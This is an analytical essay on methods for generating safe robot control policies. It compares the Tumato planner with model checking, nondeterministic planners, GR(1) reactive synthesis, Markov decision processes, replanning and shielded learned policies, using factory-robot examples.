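The policy of Dinh and Holvoet's inspection drone has 221,184 states, about 82 times as many as Tumato's larger model. By rough extrapolation, Tumato would take about 1.7 hours to generate a policy of this size at 28 milliseconds per state, or between 3.8 and 5.8 hours at the factory robot's rate. Adding the value "unknown" to each of the drone's sixteen variables would raise the 1.7-hour estimate to 33 days.

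NuSMV checked the drone's four properties in about a second, but this time can't be compared directly with Tumato's planning time. NuSMV started from a finished policy, so its time excludes the work of producing one. The benchmark computer also had a much faster processor, at 4.2 GHz. If Tumato ran four times as fast on it, 1.7 hours would become 26 minutes. Nobody knows whether planning for the drone would take as long per state as planning for the larger model. The drone has 17 actions, nearly the same number as the larger model, but an inspection flight might need longer plans.

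Dinh and Holvoet do not explain in their benchmark paper how they produced the drone's policy. It has more than 200,000 rows, so it is very unlikely that anyone filled it in by hand. Tung Dinh had presented the original planner for drones two years earlier, and the benchmark paper cites that planner as one source of such policies. If the planner generated this policy, it has handled a far larger problem than the 2023 timings cover.

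A fairer comparison would run both tools on the same specification and the same computer. Researchers could time Tumato generating the policy and NuSMV checking it, then repeat both with more alternative effects and more variables. If adding effects made NuSMV slow but not Tumato, this would support the claim that nondeterminism makes model checking impractical.

The number of revisions matters as much as the time for each one. An engineer can leave a 1.7-hour run going overnight, but if Tumato reports unsolvable states and correcting the specification takes ten attempts, the waiting adds up to 17 hours. The finished policy needs almost no computing resources to run. With one bit for each of the 17 actions, the drone's table would fit in less than half a megabyte.

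### How hard the problems are in the worst case

Two timings cannot show how a method behaves on difficult cases. Complexity theory gives limits that hold for any algorithm, although a particular robot's planning problem may be much easier than the worst case.

| Task | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| Check an LTL property | PSPACE-complete |
| Find a plan when each action has one outcome | PSPACE-complete |
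| Find a policy when actions have several outcomes | EXPTIME-complete |
| Generate a controller from an LTL formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, *n*. The hardest problems in this class, the PSPACE-complete ones, probably need exponential time, but nobody has proved this. EXPTIME-complete problems certainly need exponential time. For 2EXPTIME-complete problems, the time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. With *n* = 10, an exponential algorithm might take about a thousand steps, and a doubly exponential one more than 10³⁰⁸.

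Sistla and Clarke proved the result for checking in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics* (1985). In the same year, Lichtenstein and Pnueli showed that checking time grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the size of the model. This helps when properties are short, but the model's size is its number of states and transitions, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Long formulas also occur in practice, because developers often write their environment assumptions into the property.

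Bylander proved the result for single-outcome planning in 1994. Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) contains one proof that planning is EXPTIME-hard when actions have several possible outcomes. The proof assumes that the robot always knows its exact state. If the robot has to infer its state from incomplete observations, the problem becomes 2EXPTIME-complete. In *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989), Pnueli and Rosner analysed controllers generated from LTL for environments that may react in any way the formula allows.

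Given these results, generating a controller from LTL is provably harder than checking one against LTL. Planning with actions that have several possible outcomes is at least as hard as checking, and most researchers expect it to be harder. Vermaelen and Holvoet therefore cannot argue that generating a policy is easier in general. Their planner's advantage has to come from solving a restricted version of the problem.

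### Why generating is harder than checking

Finding an error in a finished policy means finding a state in which the policy breaks a rule. A solver can treat the state as an unknown and search all states at once. Johnson, Ribeiro and colleagues take a similar approach, using constraint programming to verify models in RoboChart, a graphical notation for robot software. They describe constraint programming as a middle way between model checking and theorem proving, because it can consider many states efficiently without listing them all.

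Generating a policy is more complicated because it requires determining whether a policy exists in which *every* state has a safe entry that leads towards the goal. A CSP can express whether suitable values exist, but it has no direct way to express "for every state", so Tumato needs a separate CSP for each state.

The factory robot also has about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ possible policies, and a checker examines only one of them. The preconditions and resources alone allow between two and eight sets of actions in each state, including the empty set, and multiplying these numbers for all 32 states gives the total.

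A planner does not have to try every possible policy. A state rule depends only on the current state and the possible next states, so the planner can reject an unsafe entry without knowing the rest of the policy. Progress towards the goal is the only requirement that connects the entries.

A planner that lists the states anyway could therefore use a simpler method. The larger model has at most 2,688 × 18 = 48,384 combinations of a state and a single action. A program could discard the combinations that break a rule, then work backwards from the goal states, marking the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. This is a small task for a laptop, even with some simultaneous actions, so much of the 75 seconds is probably due to using a general-purpose constraint solver.

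In return, the constraint-based approach gives the engineer flexibility. Vermaelen and Holvoet point out that it allows goals in different formats. A new kind of goal or rule needs only new constraints, whereas the backward search might need a new algorithm.

### The restrictions that help Tumato

Vermaelen and Holvoet acknowledge that Tumato cannot be applied directly to every planning problem with nondeterministic actions. Several restrictions make its task easier, but each has a drawback.

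Tumato's most important simplification is that only nominal effects count towards goals. Suppose each step of a five-step plan has three possible outcomes. A plan that prepared for every sequence of outcomes would have 3⁵ = 243 branches. Tumato follows a single sequence and checks three outcomes at each step, 15 in total, but this means that reaching the goal depends on the fairness assumption.

Limiting the plan length also makes planning easier. Without a limit, a plan can have exponentially many steps, which is one reason planning is hard in the worst case. With a small limit, the solver can check a proposed plan quickly, although finding one may still take exponential time. But if the limit is too low, some solvable states will appear unsolvable.

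The safety rules are also simple. Each one concerns the current state and action or the next state, so the planner doesn't need a record of earlier events. General LTL formulas don't have this restriction. For example, an engineer may want a robot that has carried a leaking workpiece to avoid workstation 2 until someone has cleaned it. Tumato needs an additional variable for this, which doubles the number of states. An LTL synthesis tool would accept the requirement as a formula and create the necessary memory itself, but the same growth would occur internally.

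Tumato assumes that the robot's state is always known. This avoids the doubly exponential problem of planning with incomplete observations, but it depends on a monitoring module working correctly.

### The participant study

Fast planning is of little use if engineers find the specification too hard to write. In a 2025 study in *Science of Computer Programming*, Vermaelen and Holvoet compared Tumato implementations with ad hoc programs, both written by participants with different levels of experience in computer science. They examined how usable each approach was, how easy it was to adapt, extend and scale up, and how effectively, safely and robustly the resulting implementations behaved. To their knowledge, no earlier study had evaluated a formal approach to safe and robust robot behaviour with participants.

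They conclude that ad hoc programming gives developers some flexibility but lacks the rigorous safety guarantees of formal methods. They also write that the study supports the hypothesis that formal methods, as implemented in Tumato, are effective for developing safe autonomous systems, particularly for managing complexity. In their LTL paper from the same year, they make the stronger claim that the evaluation "has demonstrated Tumato's effectiveness".

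The conclusion about guarantees does not depend on an experiment, because an ordinary program comes without a proof even if it never makes a mistake. An experiment could measure how often people's programs break the rules, without relying on anyone's opinion. If a participant's program chooses its actions from the state vector alone, researchers can run it on every valid state and check each result against the specification. Programs with memory would need simulation or a model checker.

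The choice of tasks may also affect the result. Tumato is well suited to robots with a few discrete variables and rules about single steps. A task that requires efficient routes or memory of earlier events would probably favour ordinary programming. Vermaelen and Holvoet, the study's only authors, also developed the current version of Tumato, so they know its strengths well. A study by people with no stake in the tool would be more convincing.

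In their summary of the study, Vermaelen and Holvoet say that the participants wrote the ad hoc programs, but they do not say who wrote the Tumato specifications. If the tool's developers wrote them, the comparison would partly measure the developers' experience with the tool. A team that wants to adopt Tumato needs to know how well newcomers do with it after a day or a week of training.

Vermaelen and Holvoet compared Tumato with ad hoc programs, which is the biggest limitation for the question of model checking. The comparison cannot show whether generating a policy is easier than writing one and checking it. A participant who wrote a program and then verified it with NuSMV would also have had a guarantee. The paper mentions two other tools that provide formal guarantees, vGOAL and Gwendolen, one of the agent languages that AJPF can verify, but the comparison does not cover them.

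A better test would assign participants at random to three groups. One would use Tumato, another would write a program and check it with a model checker, and the third would only write and test a program. All three would get the same requirements and training time. Halfway through, the researchers could add a new action or a new way for an action to fail, to show how much work each method saves when the robot changes.

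### Experience with real robots

The factory robot has executed a policy generated by Tumato, which shows that such a policy can control a physical robot. Vermaelen and Holvoet refer to a short video of it. The 2023 paper does not report how many hours the robot ran, how many workpieces it delivered or how often an action had an outcome missing from the specification. The last figure would be especially valuable because the safety guarantee depends on the specification listing every outcome.

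In 2025, Vermaelen and Holvoet recommended the approach for industries such as logistics, healthcare and field operations. The pick-and-place robot in their paper is a worked example in logic, without measurements from a real machine.

All published work with Tumato appears to come from the group at KU Leuven, and no independent team seems to have repeated the timings or the participant study. Anyone with access to the planner should be able to repeat the smaller timing fairly easily, because the 2023 paper includes the factory robot's complete specification. The paper gives only the numbers of states, actions, constraints and variables for the larger model, so another team could not reconstruct that model, which matters more for judging how Tumato scales.

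## Choosing among methods that generate safe policies

An engineer who hesitates to rely on a planner from a single research group has several alternatives, which differ mainly in what the engineer has to know about the environment. A single event, such as workstation 1 sometimes being blocked, is enough to compare them.

Suppose the factory also has a storeroom where the robot can pick up workpieces. The trip there from the corridor takes 30 units of time, compared with 10 to workstation 1, but nothing ever blocks the route. The robot is in the corridor, carrying no workpiece, with its battery charged and its belt off. At either place, a workpiece occasionally gets stuck and the robot fails to receive it.

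Tumato models the blockage as an alternative effect of the trip to workstation 1. Both ways of getting a workpiece take two steps, and Tumato ignores durations while the robot is safe, so the policy may contain either trip. If it contains the trip to workstation 1, the robot keeps attempting it while a pallet is in the way and never goes to the storeroom.

### Planners for nondeterministic domains

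Planning researchers call this type of problem *fully observable nondeterministic* (FOND) planning. Actions may have several outcomes, and the robot always knows which one occurred. The engineer supplies a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their possible outcomes. The planner returns either a strong cyclic policy, which reaches the goal if actions do not fail forever, or a *strong* policy, which reaches it within a fixed number of steps whichever outcomes occur.

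Some FOND planners, such as MBP and Gamer, use the binary decision diagrams of symbolic model checking. To find a strong cyclic policy, such a planner can start with every permitted state-action pair. It then repeatedly discards pairs that may lead to a state with no remaining action and pairs from which the goal can't be reached, until nothing changes. On the 5 × 5 grid, this procedure had to be done by hand. On the 6 × 6 grid, a FOND planner would by itself find a route that avoids the corners, whereas Tumato reports the corners as unsolvable until the engineer excludes them.

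A FOND policy only has to cover states the robot can reach from its starting state, so the robot may have no instructions if someone switches on the belt in the corridor. A Tumato policy has an entry for that state.

Other FOND planners, such as PRP, call an ordinary planner repeatedly. They find a plan as if the robot could choose each action's outcome, then plan again from any outcome the plan does not cover. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) states the conditions under which such plans form a strong cyclic policy. Every possible outcome must have a plan, and the plan for the expected next state must be the remainder of the current plan. If the robot's plan at workstation 2 is "corridor, workstation 1, receive", its plan in the corridor must be "workstation 1, receive". This rules out the endless trips between the corridor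 and workstation 2.

Geffner and Geffner's own planner writes the whole policy as one formula for a SAT solver. The formula describes a controller with *k* nodes, each with one action and a link for every outcome. The planner starts with *k* = 2 and adds nodes until the solver finds a solution. Three nodes are enough for the factory robot:

| Node | Action | Intended outcome leads to | Failure leads to |
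|---|---|---|---|
| Start | move to workstation 1 | Arrived | Start |
| Arrived | receive workpiece | Goal | Arrived |
| Goal | – | – | – |

For a strong cyclic policy, the formula defines the distance to the goal like this:

n is within j + 1 steps of the goal ⇔ *some* successor of n is within j steps of it

"Arrived" is therefore within one step of the goal and "Start" within two, so the planner accepts the controller. A strong policy requires every outcome, not just some outcome, to lead closer to the goal. Neither node meets this requirement, because each can lead back to itself. Going to the storeroom doesn't help because receiving a workpiece can fail there too. A strong planner therefore finds no policy, while a strong cyclic planner may return one that waits for the pallet forever.

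Neither answer is useful, but Geffner and Geffner offer a combination that they call *dual* planning. The engineer labels each action as fair or unfair. The trip to workstation 1 is unfair because a pallet can block every attempt, and receiving is fair because a workpiece gets stuck only by chance. With these labels, the smallest controller that works sends the robot to the storeroom, where it tries to receive a workpiece until it succeeds.

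The tests of these planners used puzzles, not robots, with a time limit of one hour per problem. In one puzzle, an agent has to get to another island. It can swim, which is shorter but may drown it, or move any animals blocking a bridge and walk across. Of 30 large versions, the SAT planner solved 29, PRP 8 and Gamer 5. Geffner and Geffner explain that a planner that ignores failures while searching keeps finding plans that end with a swim.

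The best planner depends on the problem. In a puzzle about a row of doors that open and close unpredictably, Gamer solved all 15 versions, averaging about 4 seconds, while the SAT planner solved 14, averaging about 10 minutes. PRP solved all 20 of the largest versions of a puzzle about a car with flat tyres, and the SAT planner solved none. The SAT planner has difficulty with controllers of more than 30 nodes, so it suits tasks where policies are short and failures matter.

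### Reactive synthesis

FOND planners model change as the outcome of the robot's own actions, but a factory also changes when people move around, doors close, and other robots take the free workstation. *Reactive synthesis* models these events as moves by an opponent. The engineer writes assumptions about the environment and guarantees for the robot in temporal logic, and the solver looks for a strategy that meets the guarantees against every opponent that satisfies the assumptions.

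Because synthesis from full LTL is doubly exponential, robot developers often use a fragment called GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1"). In GR(1), the assumptions and the guarantees each consist of conditions on the initial state, safety conditions on single steps, and liveness conditions of the form GF(p), meaning that p holds infinitely often. The conveyor rule is a safety guarantee, and GF(Load = loaded) is a liveness guarantee.

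GR(1) synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a case study with four sensors and three actuators, therefore correctly describes the algorithm as polynomial, and *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) also correctly calls synthesis singly exponential.

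The solver starts with the set of states where a guarantee such as "loaded" holds and works backwards. It adds every state from which some robot action leads into the set whatever the environment does. It also adds states where the robot can wait safely while the environment has yet to fulfil one of its liveness assumptions. If the robot can't reach some guarantee from a state, the solver removes that state and repeats the calculation. The robot can win from any state that remains at the end.

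If the engineer assumes nothing about workstation 1, the opponent can block it forever, so any winning strategy must eventually use the storeroom. The engineer still needs to assume that repeated attempts to receive a workpiece eventually succeed. As in dual planning, the engineer therefore decides for each action whether to assume that repeating it will eventually work.

Assumptions can also give the robot a way to cheat. Suppose there is no storeroom, but the robot can call an operator, and a blocked workstation becomes clear only after a call. The engineer assumes:

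GF(clear)

If the workstation is blocked and the robot never calls, this assumption is false. The formula "assumptions → guarantees" is then true, although the robot never picks anything up, and the solver may return this strategy as correct. Researchers call such a specification *non-well-separated*, because the robot can make the environment break its assumptions. A better assumption is:

GF(clear or not calling)

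If the robot calls forever, the workstation now has to become clear at some point. If the robot stops calling, the assumption holds anyway and the robot still has to get its workpiece. (The engineer must also assume that the workstation then stays clear until the robot has finished there.)

Conner and colleagues found that a correct strategy could fail to make progress in practice too. Their software turns a description of a robot's capabilities into a state machine. After the robot activates a capability, such as opening a fridge, the environment determines whether the outcome is "completed" or "failure". The researchers compared several ways of writing the liveness conditions in six models from four domains. Only one way produced executable controllers in all six models under both encodings. Another could produce strategies that satisfied the specification but entered cycles from which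 the robot could no longer reach its goal.

They therefore check every generated strategy for such cycles and for deadlocks, and do not build the controller if they find either. This is evidence that a policy can need further checks even when a solver has generated it from a specification.

In one simulation by Conner and colleagues, a robot had to fetch butter from a closed fridge and bread from a closed pantry. The strategy had 46 states, or 27 after the software merged equivalent ones. If the fridge does not open, the robot logs the failure and tries again. They also flew a quadcopter through gates in an indoor flight space. When the system that tracked the quadcopter's position dropped out, the controller followed the branch for that failure. They describe these flights as qualitative evidence that the parts work together.

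Conner had already worked on a larger robot. In 2016, he, Maniatopoulos, Kress-Gazit and others published *Reactive High-Level Behavior Synthesis for an Atlas Humanoid Robot*, whose method also generates a state machine from a specification in a fragment of LTL.

GR(1) is a good choice when the engineer can describe what the environment may do over time but doesn't know how likely each behavior is. The strategy has its own memory, so the engineer doesn't have to add a variable for every past event that matters. Writing assumptions that the robot cannot exploit is the difficult part.

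### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) assigns a probability to each outcome and usually a cost to each action. *Probabilistic model checkers* such as PRISM and Storm were built to analyse MDPs, but they can also generate policies from them. For example, a developer can ask for the highest probability of inspecting three sensors in any order while avoiding some area (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025).

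To minimise the expected time, a solver can calculate a value V(s) for every state s:

V(s) = min over actions a of [ time(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The solver starts with rough values and repeats the calculation until they converge. The policy then selects the action with the lowest total in each state.

Suppose the logs show that 90% of trips to workstation 1 succeed. A pallet usually stays where it is, so after a failed trip the next attempt has only a 2% chance. The state vector needs an extra variable that records whether the last trip failed. Receiving takes equally long at both places, so only the travel time matters:

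| Policy | Expected travel time |
|---|---|
| Keep trying workstation 1 | 10 + 0.1 × (10 / 0.02) = 60 |
| Always go to the storeroom | 30 |
| Try workstation 1 once, then go to the storeroom | 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 13 |

The MDP solver finds the last policy, which is what a sensible person would do. An engineer could get the same behaviour from Tumato, but would have to think of adding the variable and a reaction rule that forbids a second attempt.

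Probabilities also help when a safety measure can fail. Tumato returned no policy for the factory robot when its model included an alternative effect for stopping the conveyor. If each attempt to stop the conveyor independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that two attempts in a row both fail is 1 in 1,000,000. An MDP solver can look for the policy with the lowest risk, and the people responsible for the factory can then decide whether that risk is acceptable. A nondeterministic model doesn't include the probabilities they need to make that decision.

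Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two uses on real robots. One project deployed mobile robots in offices and care homes, where the control software solved MDPs repeatedly as the map of the building changed. In the other, underwater vehicles collected data from sensor networks, and the generated policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones in a real-world trial. The survey gives no figures for either project, including how much better the generated policies performed.

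The survey also covers *partially observable* MDPs, in which the robot must infer its state from unreliable sensors. Such a model could represent the belt sensor that sticks at "off", but none of the methods above can do so if they treat the state vector as correct.

### How accurate the probabilities need to be

Vermaelen, Holvoet and Tung Dinh surveyed planners based on MDPs in 2020, and Vermaelen and Holvoet acknowledge that some extensions can guarantee safety. But they offer a choice between an MDP with accurate probabilities and a planner with no probabilities. This leaves out most engineers, who have some data but not enough to estimate the probabilities accurately.

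How accurate the probabilities must be depends on the question. Designers who only want to know whether the robot will eventually reach its goal need to know which outcomes are possible, but not how probable each one is. Geffner and Geffner point out that the policies that reach the goal with probability 1 are exactly the strong cyclic policies of the same model without probabilities.

Choosing between workstation 1 and the storeroom requires a rough estimate of *q*, the chance of success after a failed trip. Repeated attempts take 10/*q* on average, which is less than 30 only if *q* is above one third. An engineer therefore doesn't need to know whether *q* is 1% or 10%, since both values lead to the same policy.

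A rough probability estimate is much less useful for safety. If an outcome has not occurred in 1,000 independent trips, its probability could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), so a robot that makes 300 trips a day might encounter it almost daily. Vermaelen and Holvoet's approach, which is to list the outcome as possible and forbid any action it would make dangerous, is better here.

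Engineers with limited data can also work with a range for each probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call models of this kind *uncertain* or *robust* Markov models. In the simplest version, every probability has an interval, and the solver chooses the action with the best worst case:

V(s) = min over actions a, max over P in the intervals, of [ time(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Suppose 20 of 200 first attempts to reach workstation 1 failed. The 95% interval for the failure rate is then roughly 7% to 15%. Trying once, then going to the storeroom if that fails, takes between 12.1 and 14.5 units on average, so the engineer can promise an average of at most 14.5 if the true rate lies in the interval. If the interval for a second attempt's success rate were 20% to 60%, retrying until the robot succeeded would take between 17 and 50 units on average. The solver is cautious by design and plans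 for the worst case, so it would send the robot to the storeroom, which takes 30 units, even though retrying might well be quicker.

Intervals also connect the probabilistic methods to the others. If the chance of success can be anything from 0 to 1, the environment may block the robot forever, as an opponent or an unfair action could. But an action that always has at least a 1% chance of success, whatever happened before, is fair with probability 1. An engineer who makes Tumato's fairness assumption is in practice trusting that such a lower limit exists, without specifying it.

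### Replanning at run time

A robot can also plan as if every action will work and replan when something goes wrong. This approach requires a model of the intended outcomes, but nobody has to list the failures in advance. According to Vermaelen and Holvoet, planners based on PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, generally rely on replanning.

If workstation 1 is blocked, the robot returns to the corridor and plans again. The new plan is the same as the old one unless the software has recorded the blockage, for example by marking the workstation as closed for ten minutes. If it has, the robot goes to the storeroom instead. The robot would also replan around a locked storeroom door, even if nobody had considered that possibility when writing the model.

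Replanning can work surprisingly well. A simple program called FF-Replan did best in the first planning competition for MDPs, although it ignored probabilities while planning. Little and Thiébaux later argued that the competition problems rarely contained avoidable dead ends, which are states that have no path to the goal but that a careful planner would have avoided. In Geffner and Geffner's puzzle, FF-Replan would have the agent swim to the other island, and replanning cannot help if the agent drowns. Similarly, a robot next to a staircase may fall and be unable to carry out a new plan.

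Vermaelen and Holvoet add that replanning may fail because no plan exists, and that nobody finds out until the robot is in that situation. Like replanning, Tumato plans with the intended outcomes of actions, but it does so for every state before the robot starts and checks that the other outcomes are safe.

Computing time is rarely a problem for a model as small as that of Chandler and colleagues' wheeled robot. Replanning also suits tasks with continuous choices. The simulator in Conner and colleagues' fridge example includes a planner that chooses grasp positions as well as actions, whereas a policy over discrete states leaves such details to other software. But a plan doesn't protect the robot from outcomes it leaves out, so replanning is appropriate only where the robot can recover from its mistakes or something else keeps it safe.

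### Shielding a learned policy

Some tasks are too complicated to describe as a list of actions and outcomes. For these, developers may train a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The resulting policy comes without a proof that it is safe. A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed a shield that either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects its choice. The ROSMonitoring tool, by contrast, only rejects unsafe requests.

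The engineer supplies the safety rules and a model of what each action can do. Let W be the set of states that satisfy the rules, and Out(s, a) the set of possible next states after action *a* in state *s*. The program removes from W every state in which all actions may lead out of W, and repeats this until W stops shrinking. The shield then permits an action under this condition:

permitted(a, s) ⇔ Out(s, a) ⊆ W

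The robot can therefore stay safe forever from any state in W. For the factory robot, W contains the 24 states that satisfy the conveyor rule. The program removes none of them, because a robot that stands still with its belt off stays safe. Tumato's test for a permitted action would already work as a shield here. A fast vehicle needs the repeated removal because it can be safe now but too close to a wall to stop.

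A shield does not react to the blocked workstation, because a failed trip breaks no safety rule, so the learned policy decides what to do. If the robot met blockages during training and its inputs include recent failures, it may learn to try once and then go to the storeroom, without anyone estimating the 90% or the 2%. If it never met a blockage in training, it may try forever or wait. The shield's guarantee covers only safety and, like Tumato's, depends on a complete list of outcomes and a correct state vector.

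### Matching the method to the environment

Engineers do not have to choose only one method. They could use state rules to remove every action that may cause harm, and then let an MDP solver pick the fastest of those that remain. Rough probabilities would affect only how quickly the robot delivers its workpieces. When the engineer's knowledge is limited to one kind, the following methods fit best:

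| What the engineer knows about the environment | Method | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes of each action, and that failures are temporary; people may disturb the robot | Tumato | safety after one step from any valid state; the goal if actions are fair |
| All outcomes, and which failures may last | FOND planner with fair and unfair actions | the goal from a known starting state |
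| What people, doors and other robots may do over time, but not how often | GR(1) synthesis, with a check of the finished strategy | all requirements while the assumptions hold |
| Accurate probabilities | MDP with a probabilistic model checker | expected time or probability of success |
| Ranges for the probabilities | MDP with intervals | the worst case within those ranges |
| The current situation, but not what may go wrong; mistakes are reversible | replanning at run time | the current plan, if every action works |
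| The hazards, but not a good way to do the task | learned policy with a shield | safety only |
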